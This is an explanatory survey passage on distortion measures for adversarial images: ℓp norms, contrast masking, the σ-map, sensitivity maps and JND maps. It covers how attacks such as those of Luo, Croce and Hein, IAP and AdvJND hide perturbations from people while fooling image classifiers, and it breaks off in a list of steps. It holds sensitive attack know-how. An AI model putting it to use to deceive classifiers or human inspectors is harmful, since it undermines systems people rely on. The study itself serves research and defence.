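# Learned and hand-crafted measures of visible distortion for adversarial examples

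## What a distortion measure does in an adversarial attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Much of the research concerns photographs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, includes a picture of a robin that an image classifier labels correctly with 98.23% confidence. Shifting each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range makes the classifier give a wrong label, though a person still sees the same robin.

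The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, and a distortion measure assigns a number to how visible that difference is. Attackers need such a measure to keep their changes hidden, and people who build defences need one to define the slight changes they are defending against.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes these as evasion attacks, in which the attacker modifies the inputs to a trained model without interfering with its training. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it, and may only be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters. The attacker's knowledge affects how they find which pixels to change, but it has little bearing on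 the distortion measure, which they compute from the images and not from the model under attack.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and D(x, x′) for the distortion between them. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, define the attack as a search for the nearest image with a different label:

$$\min_{x'} D(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_r f_r(x') \neq \arg\max_r f_r(x), \quad x' \in C$$

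Here $f_r$ is the classifier's score for class r, and C is the set of valid images, for example those with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Many attacks turn the problem round. They fix a budget ε and look for the image within that budget that does the most damage, where the loss L measures how badly the classifier does on the true label y:

$$\max_{x'} L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x,x') \le \varepsilon, \quad x' \in C$$

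The threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make. In either version, the distortion measure D defines what "slightly" means, so changing D changes which images count as adversarial, even if the classifier stays the same.

The usual choice for D is an ℓp norm of the perturbation δ = x′ − x:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting p = 2 gives ℓ2, the Euclidean length. As p approaches infinity, the formula approaches ℓ∞, the largest single change in the image. The symbol ℓ0 denotes the number of changed pixels. For colour images, Croce and Hein count a pixel once, however many of its three colour channels have changed. An attack that tries to keep this count low is called a sparse attack.

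Norms are convenient to implement and to study mathematically, which is the reason *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, gives for using them. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports weaker reasons. Of 27 well-cited papers whose attacks relied on pixel norms, half used them because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) still describes p = 1, 2 and ∞ as defaults that researchers adopt without further investigation.

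### Equal norms, unequal visibility

For example, an attack might add the same perturbation (0, +12, 0, −16, 0) to two rows of five grey pixels, one from a clear sky and one from foliage. Pixel values range from 0 to 255.

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 200, 201, 200, 200, 201 | 200, 213, 200, 184, 201 |
| Foliage | 60, 140, 85, 170, 45 | 60, 152, 85, 154, 45 |

In both rows ℓ0 is 2, ℓ∞ is 16 and ℓ2 is √(144 + 256) = 20. Neighbouring sky pixels differed by at most one level before the change and differ by 13 to 17 after it, which leaves a light speck and a dark one on a plain background. Neighbouring foliage pixels differed by 55 to 125 levels before the change and differ by 67 to 109 after it, so the row is as uneven as before. No choice of p can distinguish the two cases, because the formula contains only δ, not the pixel values it is added to.

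Croce and Hein raise the same difficulty with applying one limit to every pixel. The limit has to be tiny to keep changes in the sky hidden, even though the foliage could hide much larger ones. In one of their illustrations, an attack that altered only 0.04% of the pixels left plainly visible marks, so changing few pixels does not always keep the changes hidden.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue against using "the ℓp distance is at most ε" as a stand-in for "the two images look alike". They argue that the condition is not necessary, because images that look alike can be more than ε apart, and not sufficient, because images within ε of each other can look different.

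Two images can look alike even when the ℓp distance between them is large. Sharif and colleagues show this with two examples from earlier work, in which slightly rotating or shifting a 32 × 32 image makes a network label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. People see nearly the same picture before and after. Yet at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values change, the ℓ2 distance is at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the largest single change is at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

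They ran three online studies with 399 people in all to show that closeness is not sufficient either. Separate groups of people labelled unaltered images, ordinary adversarial examples, and adversarial examples made to mislead people as well as the network. The perturbations in the two adversarial sets had about the same norm. If people who see the original disagree with people who see the altered version about what is in the picture, the two images are unlikely to look alike. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

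| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial | Made to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, 4–5% of pixels (handwritten digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 of 6 (small colour photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.1 (small colour photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digits are the most striking case, but also the most artificial, since a member of the team edited them by hand. The studies show that the thresholds allow such images but, as Sharif and colleagues acknowledge, not that real attacks produce them. A tighter threshold might exclude every image that fools people, but it might also exclude the successful attacks.

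An unnecessary condition rules out some well-hidden changes, so an attacker overlooks them and a defender does not protect against them. An insufficient condition is arguably worse for the defender, who may train a model to keep the old label for an image that people would now label differently.

### What people notice

Asking people to name an object is a coarse test, because people can notice changes far too small to alter what they think the object is. Psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, has a finer unit called the just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change that an observer detects at a stated rate, usually half the time. The definition includes a rate because the same person can detect a faint change on one trial and miss it on the next.

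Sen and colleagues used this idea to test every pixel norm at once. Their observers increased a perturbation step by step until they first noticed it, and 42 of the 68 observers passed the attentiveness checks. Most of the perturbations changed s colour values by the same amount a, so their ℓp norm was $a\,s^{1/p}$. For any p, two such patterns with the same s have equal norms exactly when they have the same a. If any pixel norm matched perception, people would therefore notice both patterns at the same a.

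No single ℓp norm matches what people notice for every image and every pattern of change. On a photograph of a cat, a change to 288 red values scattered at random became noticeable at a median of 62 levels, but 37 levels were enough when the 288 red values lay around the eyes. Colour also mattered. On a panda, the median was 57.5 levels for 288 scattered red values and 31 for all three channels of 96 scattered pixels, which is also 288 values. The experiment used only three photographs, and the observers could go back to the original at will, which a real inspector may not be able to do. Even so, one clear failure is enough to refute the claim that some p works in every case. Some norms still match perception better than others. Among the measures that Sen and colleagues compared, ℓ3 varied least across the images that people found just noticeable, though it still varied a good deal.

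The visibility of a change depends on where it is in the image, partly because some features, such as a cat's eyes, attract attention. Most distortion measures try to capture a different reason, contrast masking, which means that people notice a change less in busy regions than in smooth ones. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2018) builds an attack around contrast masking. It demonstrates the effect by changing ten pixels by the same amount in two copies of a photograph. The changes are hard to find on a cluttered desk and easy to see on a plain black bag.

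In *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*, Winkler and Süsstrunk had 13 observers pick which of two grey-scale images contained noise, and adjusted the noise to find each person's threshold. The threshold was lowest on a uniform grey field. For the other images, it rose with the local standard deviation, the spread of pixel values within a small square. For white noise, the correlation between the two was 95% on logarithmic scales. The fitted slope was 0.74, so doubling the local spread raises the amount of noise that goes unseen by a factor of about 1.7. *Just Noticeable Difference Model for Images with Color Sensitivity* also uses a threshold that grows more slowly as contrast increases, on the grounds that the classical linear rule overestimates how much a high-contrast region can hide.

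In Winkler and Süsstrunk's study, the model that fitted the thresholds used the smoothest small square in the noisy region. Properties of the whole image, such as its total energy, did not predict the thresholds. Observers reported looking for the spot where the noise was easiest to see, so an adversarial perturbation may be about as visible as its most visible patch, even if the rest is well hidden.

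The visibility of a distortion depends on more than how busy the background is. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* describes the standard effect, in which a texture appears to have less contrast as the energy of a similar background texture increases. But *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* reports that observers were most sensitive to the targets that most resembled their backgrounds. This was because of phase, which is roughly how the light and dark parts of the target line up with those of the background. Changing only the phase could make a target easy to see or impossible to detect. A rule that records only how much the pixels vary can't account for this effect.

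### Maps and distances

One of the two forms of distortion measure is the visibility map, which is computed from the original image alone and gives each pixel a number for how noticeable a change there would be. Published maps use opposite scales. A high value means that a change is well hidden in Croce and Hein's σ-map, which applies a fixed formula to each pixel and its immediate neighbours, but noticeable in the learned distortion map of *GreedyFool* (2020), a sparse attack.

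A whole-image distance takes both images and returns one number. SSIM, the structural similarity index, is a fixed formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and a higher score means the images are more alike. LPIPS, the learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the features that a deep network computes from each image, and a lower score means they are more alike. The ℓp norms are also whole-image distances, but very simple ones.

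A map is computed from the original image before the attack begins, and it shows the attacker where to make changes. But it cannot account for the perturbation itself. Fifty changes that would each go unnoticed may together form a visible line, which the map cannot reflect. A distance could, because it is computed from both images. Luo and colleagues turn a map into a distance by weighting the change at each pixel by its visibility and adding up the results.

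### Four jobs for one number

Any distortion measure can be used in an attack in four ways. The first is as a hard limit, like the budget ε above. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, replace the norm in the limit with SSIM, and *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS. Croce and Hein's σ-map sets a separate limit for each pixel. A hard limit is difficult to design because the same ε should correspond to the same visible distortion on every image. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and let users choose the largest allowed distance for each image.

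The measure can instead be a penalty in the loss. The attacker then minimises a sum, such as

$$L_{\text{attack}}(x') + \lambda\, D(x,x')$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the classifier errs and λ sets the price of visibility. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) sorts the classic norm-based attacks along this line: L-BFGS and C&W put the distance into the objective, while FGSM and BIM impose it as a constraint. A penalty gives no guarantee about any single image. It also needs a D that responds smoothly to small changes, because these attacks usually follow gradients.

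A distortion measure can guide an attack by helping to choose which pixels to change. Luo and colleagues calculate how much a small change to each pixel would advance the attack, divide by how noticeable the change would be, and alter the pixels with the highest ratios. They recalculate and repeat until the total distortion reaches the limit, so the same measure both guides the changes and limits their total. If a measure is used only for guidance, its absolute values hardly matter. It needs to rank the pixels within each image well, but its values need not be comparable between images.

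Finally, a distortion measure can serve as a score reported after the attack. Attack papers normally report a fooling rate, which is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies, along with a measure of how visible the changes are. Guo and colleagues list the usual measures, including SSIM, LPIPS and the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a rescaled form of the average squared pixel change. They add that researchers sometimes also run studies with people, because the computed scores do not always agree with human vision. A score is most informative when the attack did not optimise it. If an attack spent a thousand steps lowering LPIPS, a low LPIPS score is weak evidence about what people would see.

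### Hand-crafted and learned

*GreedyFool* calls the σ-map "hand-crafted", a term that fits any measure whose formula researchers wrote from an idea about vision, such as contrast masking, though they may still tune a constant or two. In a learned measure, training on examples sets the parameters, often millions of them.

Only some learned measures are trained on human judgements. LPIPS weights its network features to fit a dataset of human judgements about which images look alike, although the features come from a network trained to classify images. The map in *GreedyFool* instead gets its training signal from a second network, in an arrangement called a generative adversarial network (GAN).

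A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator g turns an input z, often random noise, into an image. The discriminator q receives either a real image from a dataset or one of the generator's, and outputs the probability that the image is real. Training alternates between them: one step adjusts the discriminator to tell the two kinds of image apart more accurately, and the next adjusts the generator to make that harder. In symbols,

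$$\min_g \max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log q(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - q(g(z)))]$$

where the first average runs over real images and the second over generated ones. Ideally the process ends when the discriminator can do no better than output one half every time. In *GreedyFool* the generator receives a photograph and produces a distortion map, and the discriminator tries to separate original images from copies perturbed according to that map. The map therefore reflects what a network can detect, and whether people detect the same things is a separate question that only people can settle.

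## Visibility maps from the variation among neighbouring pixels

The simplest visibility maps are based on contrast masking. They measure how much the pixel values vary around each pixel, and treat a change as better hidden where the variation is greater. They need no training and no data other than the image. Luo and colleagues proposed one such map in 2018, and Croce and Hein another in 2019. Although the two maps can use almost the same neighbouring pixels, they give opposite results for some ordinary parts of an image.

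### Sensitivity from a square window

Luo and colleagues start with a square of n × n pixels centred on pixel i. If $S_i$ is the set of pixels in the square and μ is their average value, the standard deviation is

$$SD(x_i) = \Big( \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{k \in S_i} |x_k - \mu|^2 \Big)^{1/2}$$

With n = 3, the square contains the pixel and its eight neighbours. The sensitivity of the pixel is the inverse,

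$$\mathrm{Sen}(x_i) = \frac{1}{SD(x_i)}$$

so a high value means that a change is noticeable. To get a distance between two whole images, they multiply the change at each pixel by its sensitivity and add up the results:

$$D(x, x') = \sum_i |x'_i - x_i| \; \mathrm{Sen}(x_i)$$

Their printed formula omits the absolute value signs it needs. Without them, brightening one pixel and darkening an equally sensitive one by the same amount would give a distance of zero.

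D is a weighted ℓ1 norm. If every pixel had the same standard deviation s, D would be the total absolute change divided by s, however the attacker spread that change over the image. At pixels with a sensitivity of 3.5, a single change of 0.5 adds 1.75 to D, and so do fifty changes of 0.01 together. On a scale from 0 to 255, the single change is a jump of about 128 levels, while the fifty small changes are shifts of fewer than three levels each. Most people would probably find the single jump easier to see.

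The size of the square is a free choice. A larger square gives a steadier estimate of the texture but spreads the influence of every edge further. With n = 3, a sky pixel next to a dark roof has a high standard deviation because its square includes three roof pixels. With n = 7, sky pixels in all three columns nearest the roof have a high standard deviation. The map marks all these pixels as good places to hide distortion, although most of their surroundings are plain sky.

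### The σ-map

Croce and Hein wanted to avoid changing pixels along exactly horizontal or vertical edges, where changes are easy to spot. They also wanted to change a pixel's brightness while roughly keeping its colour.

For each pixel i and colour channel j, they take the standard deviation of three values in a row, namely the pixel and its left and right neighbours. They do the same for the pixel and its neighbours above and below. The σ-map uses the smaller of the two:

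$$\sigma_{ij} = \sqrt{\min\{\sigma_{ij}^{(x)}, \sigma_{ij}^{(y)}\}}$$

A high σ means that a change is well hidden, which is the opposite of the scale for Sen. The attacker may replace the value $x_{ij}$ only with

$$y_{ij} = (1 + \lambda_i \sigma_{ij})\, x_{ij}, \qquad -\kappa \le \lambda_i \le \kappa$$

and the result must stay between 0 and 1. The attacker chooses $\lambda_i$ for each pixel, while κ is a fixed number that sets how generous the limits are across the whole image. For greyscale images there is no colour to preserve, so the rule is simply

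$$y_i = x_i + \lambda_i \sigma_i$$

In their robustness tests, Croce and Hein set κ to 0.4 for CIFAR-10's small colour photographs and 0.8 for MNIST's greyscale handwritten digits.

Taking the minimum of the horizontal and vertical standard deviations protects edges. On a vertical edge, pixel values jump from left to right but stay the same from top to bottom. The vertical standard deviation is zero, so the minimum is zero and the pixel cannot change. If the formula used the larger value or the average, the same pixel could change a lot. Croce and Hein show a photograph in which an unrestricted attack altered pixels along such edges. The breaks in the lines are obvious, even where the new colour is close to that of a neighbouring pixel.

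The colour stays roughly the same because each pixel has only one λ, so its three channels all become brighter or all become darker. For example, take a brown pixel with red, green and blue values of (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), with σ equal to 0.5 in every channel. Setting λ to 0.4 multiplies each value by 1.2 and gives (0.72, 0.48, 0.24), a lighter brown. Saturation, defined as one minus the smallest channel divided by the largest, is 0.67 before and after. If the attacker could raise some channels and lower others by the same amounts, the pixel could become (0.48, 0.48, 0.24), which is olive.

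The match is only rough because σ usually differs between channels. If σ were 0.5 for red, 0.3 for green and 0.1 for blue, the same λ would give (0.72, 0.448, 0.208) and raise the saturation to 0.71.

Multiplying by the pixel's own value has the side effect of letting bright pixels change more than dark ones. In a checkerboard of light grey (0.8) and dark grey (0.2), every pixel away from the border has the same σ, but the light pixels can change four times as much. A black pixel cannot change at all, however much its neighbours vary. The greyscale rule adds instead of multiplying, so it does not have this effect.

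The square root raises small values proportionally more than large ones. For example, a standard deviation of 0.01 becomes 0.1, while 0.25 becomes 0.5. Croce and Hein included it to allow more adversarial examples while still ruling out changes where the variation is zero. With the square root, doubling the local variation raises the allowed change by a factor of about 1.4. Under Luo and colleagues' formula, doubling it allows a change twice as large for the same distortion score. The thresholds that Winkler and Süsstrunk measured rose by a factor of about 1.7, which lies between the two. The comparison is loose, since their observers looked for noise spread over a region and not for single altered pixels. But it suggests that Luo and colleagues' formula overstates the advantage of busy regions and Croce and Hein's understates it.

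In the earlier example, a row of grey sky pixels and a row of grey foliage pixels each had two pixels changed, by +12 and −16. If the columns vary at least as much as the rows, the colour rule with κ = 0.4 allows changes of only about 3 levels out of 255 to the two sky pixels, but about 20 and 31 to the two foliage pixels. Both changes are therefore too large for the sky and acceptable in the foliage, although every ℓp norm gives the two rows the same score.

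### Three patches compared

The table shows the values of both maps at the centre pixel of three 3×3-pixel greyscale patches. The last column gives the largest change the greyscale rule allows with κ = 0.8.

| Patch | SD | Sen | σ | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, every pixel 0.5 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical edge, columns 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.283 | 3.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkerboard of 0.2 and 0.8, centre 0.8 | 0.298 | 3.35 | 0.532 | ±0.43 |

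In the edge patch, the average is 0.6. Three pixels are 0.4 below it and six are 0.2 above it, so the variance is (3 × 0.16 + 6 × 0.04)/9 = 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.283. For the σ-map, the horizontal values are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, which also have a standard deviation of 0.283. But the vertical values are all 0.8, so their standard deviation is zero, and σ is therefore zero too.

In the checkerboard, the centre pixel has a neighbour of 0.2 on every side. The standard deviation is 0.283 in both directions, and its square root is 0.532. Multiplying by κ gives 0.43. The centre pixel could therefore fall from 0.8 to 0.37 or rise to the maximum of 1.

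Sensitivity differs by only about 5% between the edge and the checkerboard, but the σ-map rules out any change to the edge and allows a very large one to the checkerboard. The two measures differ because SD depends only on which values are in the square, while σ also depends on how they are arranged.

The σ-map does not protect diagonal edges. A patch with rows of (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), (0.2, 0.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) contains the same nine values as the vertical edge, so SD is still 0.283. But the horizontal and vertical directions now both cross the edge, so σ rises from zero to 0.532, the same as for the checkerboard. Croce and Hein set out to protect only edges aligned with the axes, so the formula works as intended. Leaving diagonal edges unprotected may even make some sense, because a diagonal edge on a pixel grid is already a staircase, and an altered pixel might look like another step.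 But they do not test whether people overlook changes along diagonal edges.

The maps agree only on the flat patch, where Luo and colleagues' formula requires dividing by zero. An attack that avoids flat regions never has to perform that division, but it becomes a problem when someone uses D to score other attacks, which may well change flat regions.

### Evidence that the maps match perception

Luo and colleagues used their distance D to score other attacks as well as their own. They ran their attack and three older ones on the 10,000 test images in each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and stopped each attack as soon as the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen at random. On MNIST, their attack had a distance of 44.78, against 80.34 for JSMA, an attack that changes selected pixels by the maximum amount. On CIFAR-10, the distances were 51.98 and 92.25. They concluded that D is an appropriate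 measure of how similar two images are, because their attack had the lowest distances and its images also looked the least altered.

This argument is largely circular. Their attack uses sensitivity to choose which pixels to change, so it should score well on a distance weighted by sensitivity. It could have won even if sensitivity had nothing to do with human vision. The evaluation they describe as using human perception consists of eight original images shown beside their altered versions. Readers can judge these, but no observers took part in a controlled test.

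The scores of the older attacks are slightly better evidence because none of those attacks uses sensitivity. JSMA had the largest distance and also left the most visible marks in the example images. But a much cruder measure, such as the largest single change, would probably have ranked JSMA last too.

Most of each MNIST image is a uniform background, where SD is zero and any change should make the distance infinite. FGSM, one of the older attacks, tends to change pixels all over the image, yet its distance is finite. The calculation must have included some minimum value or exception that the formula lacks, and the MNIST scores could depend heavily on it. Luo and colleagues also explain at length why distances are larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, although the MNIST distances they report are smaller. They say they found empirically that a distance below 70 attracts little human attention,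 but they do not describe a test.

Croce and Hein also rely on example images, but their comparison is more informative. They ran a sparse attack with no limit on the size of each change, with the same limit for every pixel, and with limits from the σ-map. The uniform limit was 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for larger photographs from ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset. Some changes were still visible under the uniform limit because they clashed with neighbouring colours or appeared on a plain background. With the σ-map, the changes are hard to find even in enlarged sections of the photographs. The attack is similar each time, so the difference comes mainly from the limits, but the researchers themselves judged what was visible.

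Croce and Hein also report that the σ-map worked less well with a second attack, σ-PGD, which kept within the same limits with the same κ but produced more visible changes. They suggest this is because σ-PGD always changes as many pixels as it can and sometimes pushes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. If two neighbours can each change by 0.1, the difference between them can grow by 0.2 without either exceeding its limit. Lowering κ from 0.8 to 0.6 on MNIST, and from 0.4 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10, made the changes less visible, but the attack succeeded less often. A value of κ that hides the changes from one attack may therefore be too high for another.

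A more independent check comes from Karli, Sen and Temizel (2022), in *Improving Perceptual Quality of Adversarial Images Using Perceptual Distance Minimization*. They used the σ-map as a set of weights instead of limits. They first rescaled it so that its squared values added up to one:

$$V_{ij} = \frac{\sigma_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{h,w} \sigma_{hw}^2}}$$

They then multiplied the perturbation by V at each step of an existing attack, which shifts more of the perturbation into busy regions and removes the need to choose κ. The weighting weakens an attack of fixed strength, so they adjusted the strength until the weighted and unweighted versions had the same fooling rate. They scored the results with LPIPS, a distance between deep network features, which the weighting does not optimise.

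Weighting usually lowered LPIPS. In one comparison on ImageNet photographs, with a 70% fooling rate, LPIPS fell from 0.0016 to 0.0012 while the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation rose from 0.38 to 0.49. The perturbation was larger but scored as less visible, as contrast masking predicts. However, both LPIPS scores are so close to zero that people might not notice any difference. For one combination of attack and classifier, weighting raised the ℓ2 norm but left LPIPS at 0.0033.

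Karli and colleagues found that weighting worked best on photographs with a plain background, such as sky, sea or a wall. It helped little with an umbrella photograph that was busy almost everywhere, or a flag photograph with only a narrow busy region. This is expected, because the method moves the perturbation from smooth regions to busy ones and so needs a reasonable amount of both.

### What a small window leaves out

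*GreedyFool* gives two reasons for learning a map instead of using the σ-map. The σ-map uses only a 3 × 3 patch around each pixel, and it depends so heavily on frequency (how rapidly the values change across the image) that it may not reflect what the picture shows.

The σ-map uses only the pixel and its four direct neighbours, without the corners of the 3 × 3 patch. A single light pixel of 0.8 on a plain background of 0.2 therefore has a σ of 0.532, the same as the centre of the checkerboard. Luo and colleagues' formula includes the corners, so it gives the isolated pixel a sensitivity of 5.30, compared with 3.35 for the checkerboard.

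The σ-map depends on frequency because it compares only adjacent pixels. In a pattern of stripes ten pixels wide, most pixels have neighbours of the same value, so the map treats the inside of each stripe as flat. The map also depends on image resolution. Doubling the width and height of a smoothly shaded picture roughly halves the difference between neighbours and lowers σ by about 30%, even if a person views both versions at the same physical size.

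A standard deviation also ignores the order of the values. A steady ramp of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 has the same standard deviation as the uneven sequence 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. Gentle shading across a curved wall can therefore count as texture, though it probably hides much less distortion. A larger square would detect broader patterns, but it would also extend the misleading zone around every edge and would still ignore order.

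The objection about content is harder to answer with any formula of this kind. A cat's eyes contain strong contrasts, so both maps would probably mark them as good places to hide a change. But in Sen and colleagues' experiment, people noticed changes around the eyes sooner than changes scattered over the photograph. This result is only suggestive, because the changes around the eyes were also closer together, which may have made them easier to see.

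The σ-map does have these gaps, but it does not follow that a learned map fills them. A network that receives the whole image could in principle learn to treat eyes differently from leaves, though whether it does depends on its training.

### Sensitivity in a 2025 patch attack

Researchers still use local variation. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) cites Croce and Hein's limits alongside learned distortion maps as ways to make sparse perturbations less visible. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) combine the two hand-crafted maps in an adversarial patch attack, which changes only one region of the image. In their main experiments, this region is 84 × 84 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, or about 14% of its area.

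They average the standard deviations over the three colour channels, take the smaller of the horizontal and vertical results, and invert its square root as Luo and colleagues invert SD:

$$\mathrm{Sens}(x_i) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i + c}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\min\{\sigma_i^{(x)}, \sigma_i^{(y)}\}}$$

A high value means that a change would be noticeable, as it does for Luo and colleagues, but edges aligned with the axes now get the highest values, as Croce and Hein intended. The small constant c prevents division by zero and determines how strongly the map discourages changes to flat regions. With c = 0.01, the flat patch and the vertical edge in the table both have a sensitivity of 100, compared with about 1.8 for the checkerboard. With c = 0.001, the first two rise to 1,000 and the checkerboard's value barely changes.

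Dutta and Zhang use this sensitivity three times, first to decide where to put the patch. They make a heat map of the regions that matter most to the classifier's decision, divide it by the sensitivity at each pixel, and add up the ratios inside every possible square. The square with the highest total strongly affects the classifier and can also hide large changes.

They then use Luo and colleagues' distance as a penalty while the attack adjusts the patch. Their version includes the absolute values and averages over the pixels in the patch:

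$$D(x, x') = \frac{1}{hw} \sum_{i \in \text{patch}} \mathrm{Sens}(x_i)\, |x_i - x'_i|$$

where h and w are the height and width of the patch.

Sensitivity also controls the size of each step. The attack multiplies all three channels of a pixel by the same factor, which is further from one where sensitivity is low. This preserves the proportions of red, green and blue exactly, unless a value reaches the limit of the valid range, whereas Croce and Hein's separate σ for each channel preserves them only roughly. Croce and Hein also limit the total change, but this attack does not. Even a pixel in a flat region can change a lot over many steps, because c keeps its sensitivity finite.

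The penalty contributes very little. When Dutta and Zhang varied its weight on ImageNet photographs, LPIPS inside the patch was 0.111 with no penalty and 0.108 at the best setting. The step rule matters far more. Replacing it with Adam, a standard optimisation method, raised LPIPS from 0.070 to 0.662, while the success rate increased only from 99.4% to 100%. Because Adam neither scales its steps by sensitivity nor keeps the channels in proportion, the comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from the map and how much from preserving the colour.

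They also tested the complete attack on people, which neither Luo and colleagues nor Croce and Hein did. The 28 participants all had a background in machine learning, and each saw 20 pairs of clean and altered images. Participants identified the altered image in 4.2% of the pairs made with the new attack, and in 94.5% of those made with a comparison attack that could change each value in the patch by up to 16/255. They could also answer that both images looked clean, so some may have had suspicions they did not report. If they had been forced to choose one image, guessing alone would have been right about 50% of the time. The gap between the two attacks is still very large, but it reflects the combined effect of the placement, the colour rule and the sensitivity map.

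Dutta and Zhang acknowledge that individual pixels can still become unnaturally bright or dark compared with their neighbours, because the attack updates each pixel independently of those around it.

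## Fixed maps from vision science and from steganography

The σ-map and Luo and colleagues' sensitivity formula both come from research on adversarial attacks, and both compare each pixel with only a few neighbours. Attackers have also borrowed fixed maps that draw on more of the image from two older fields, image compression and steganography (the hiding of messages in images). Engineers who compress images need to know how much error they can leave in each region before viewers notice. Steganographers need to know which pixels they can change without triggering a detector.

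### The JND map

A JND map gives each pixel a threshold in grey levels, the largest change a viewer should fail to notice there. A higher threshold means the pixel can hide a larger change. *Towards Top-Down Just Noticeable Difference Estimation of Natural Images* (2021) traces the pixel-level versions to a model by Chou and Li, which combines contrast masking with luminance adaptation (how the threshold varies with background brightness). *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024), a paper on hiding identifying marks in images, describes one version in detail.

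The background brightness B is a weighted average over a 5 × 5 window. It leaves out the centre pixel and counts the eight nearest neighbours double. On a scale from 0 to 255, the luminance threshold is

$$LA = \begin{cases} 17\left(1 - \sqrt{B/127}\right) + 3 & B \le 127 \\ \frac{3}{128}(B - 127) + 3 & B > 127 \end{cases}$$

The threshold is 20 levels on a black background, falls to 3 on mid-grey and rises to 6 on white. The formula gives by far the highest thresholds in dark regions, although *Watermark Anything* describes this as lower sensitivity in bright ones. According to *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020), which uses a similar formula in an attack, the luminance model is based on Weber's law and experiments with uniform backgrounds.

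For contrast masking, the map uses the gradient C, which measures how steeply the brightness changes across a pixel. A Sobel filter computes it by subtracting the left column of the 3 × 3 patch from the right column, and the top row from the bottom row, with double weight on the middle pixel of each. C is the length of the vector formed by the two differences, and

$$CM = \frac{16\, C^{2.4}}{C^2 + 26^2}$$

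Where the gradient is weak, doubling it raises CM about fivefold. Where it is strong, doubling it raises CM by a factor of only 1.3, so a very sharp edge hides little more than a sharp one. The two thresholds combine as

$$H = LA + CM - \gamma \min(LA, CM)$$

The last term subtracts part of the smaller effect, because the two effects overlap and a sum would count some of the masking twice. With γ = 1, H is the larger of the two. For colour images, *Watermark Anything* doubles the threshold in the blue channel, because people are less sensitive to shifts in blue than in red or green.

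Published versions differ substantially. *Active Image Indexing* (Fernandez, Douze and colleagues, 2022) sets γ, which *Watermark Anything* leaves unspecified, to 0.3 and multiplies CM by 0.115. At a sharp edge between levels 51 and 204, CM is 208 levels without that factor and 24 with it. A change of 208 levels out of 255 would be obvious, so without the factor CM makes sense only as a relative map. *Active Image Indexing* also omits the "+ 3" for dark backgrounds, which makes the luminance threshold jump from 0 to 3 at mid-grey.

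The next table gives the JND map's values for the three greyscale patches from the previous section, assuming each pattern continues beyond the 3 × 3 patch. These values use the luminance formula above with Fernandez and colleagues' factor of 0.115 and γ of 0.3. The σ-map column gives the largest change allowed by Croce and Hein's greyscale rule with κ = 0.8.

| Patch | σ-map limit (levels) | JND threshold (levels) |
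|---|---|---|
| Flat mid-grey | 0 | 3 |
| Vertical edge, 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 | 26 |
| One-pixel checkerboard of 0.2 and 0.8 | 109 | 3 |

The maps disagree about all three. The JND map allows the largest change at the vertical edge, where the σ-map allows none. On the checkerboard, the left and right columns are identical and so are the top and bottom rows, so the gradient is zero and the JND map gives this busy pattern the same threshold as a flat area. Real textures are rarely this regular, but the example shows that "variation among neighbouring pixels" can mean quite different things. On the flat patch, the JND map is probably more realistic, since a change of one or two levels in a uniform grey area is hard to see.

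A threshold in grey levels also assumes a particular viewer and screen, and an attacker seldom knows the viewing conditions. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) notes that the JND depends on display size, viewing distance and lighting, and recommends reporting these conditions with any threshold.

### AdvJND

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *AdvJND*, used a JND map to reshape the perturbations of two existing attacks. FGSM changes every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the classifier's loss. I-FGSM repeats this in smaller steps and keeps the total change to each value within ε. AdvJND takes the perturbation from either attack and modifies it in four steps:

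1. Compute the JND for every pixel in each colour channel, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The formula takes the larger of a texture threshold and a luminance threshold, as H does when γ = 1.
2. Square every JND, which widens the gap between busy and smooth regions.
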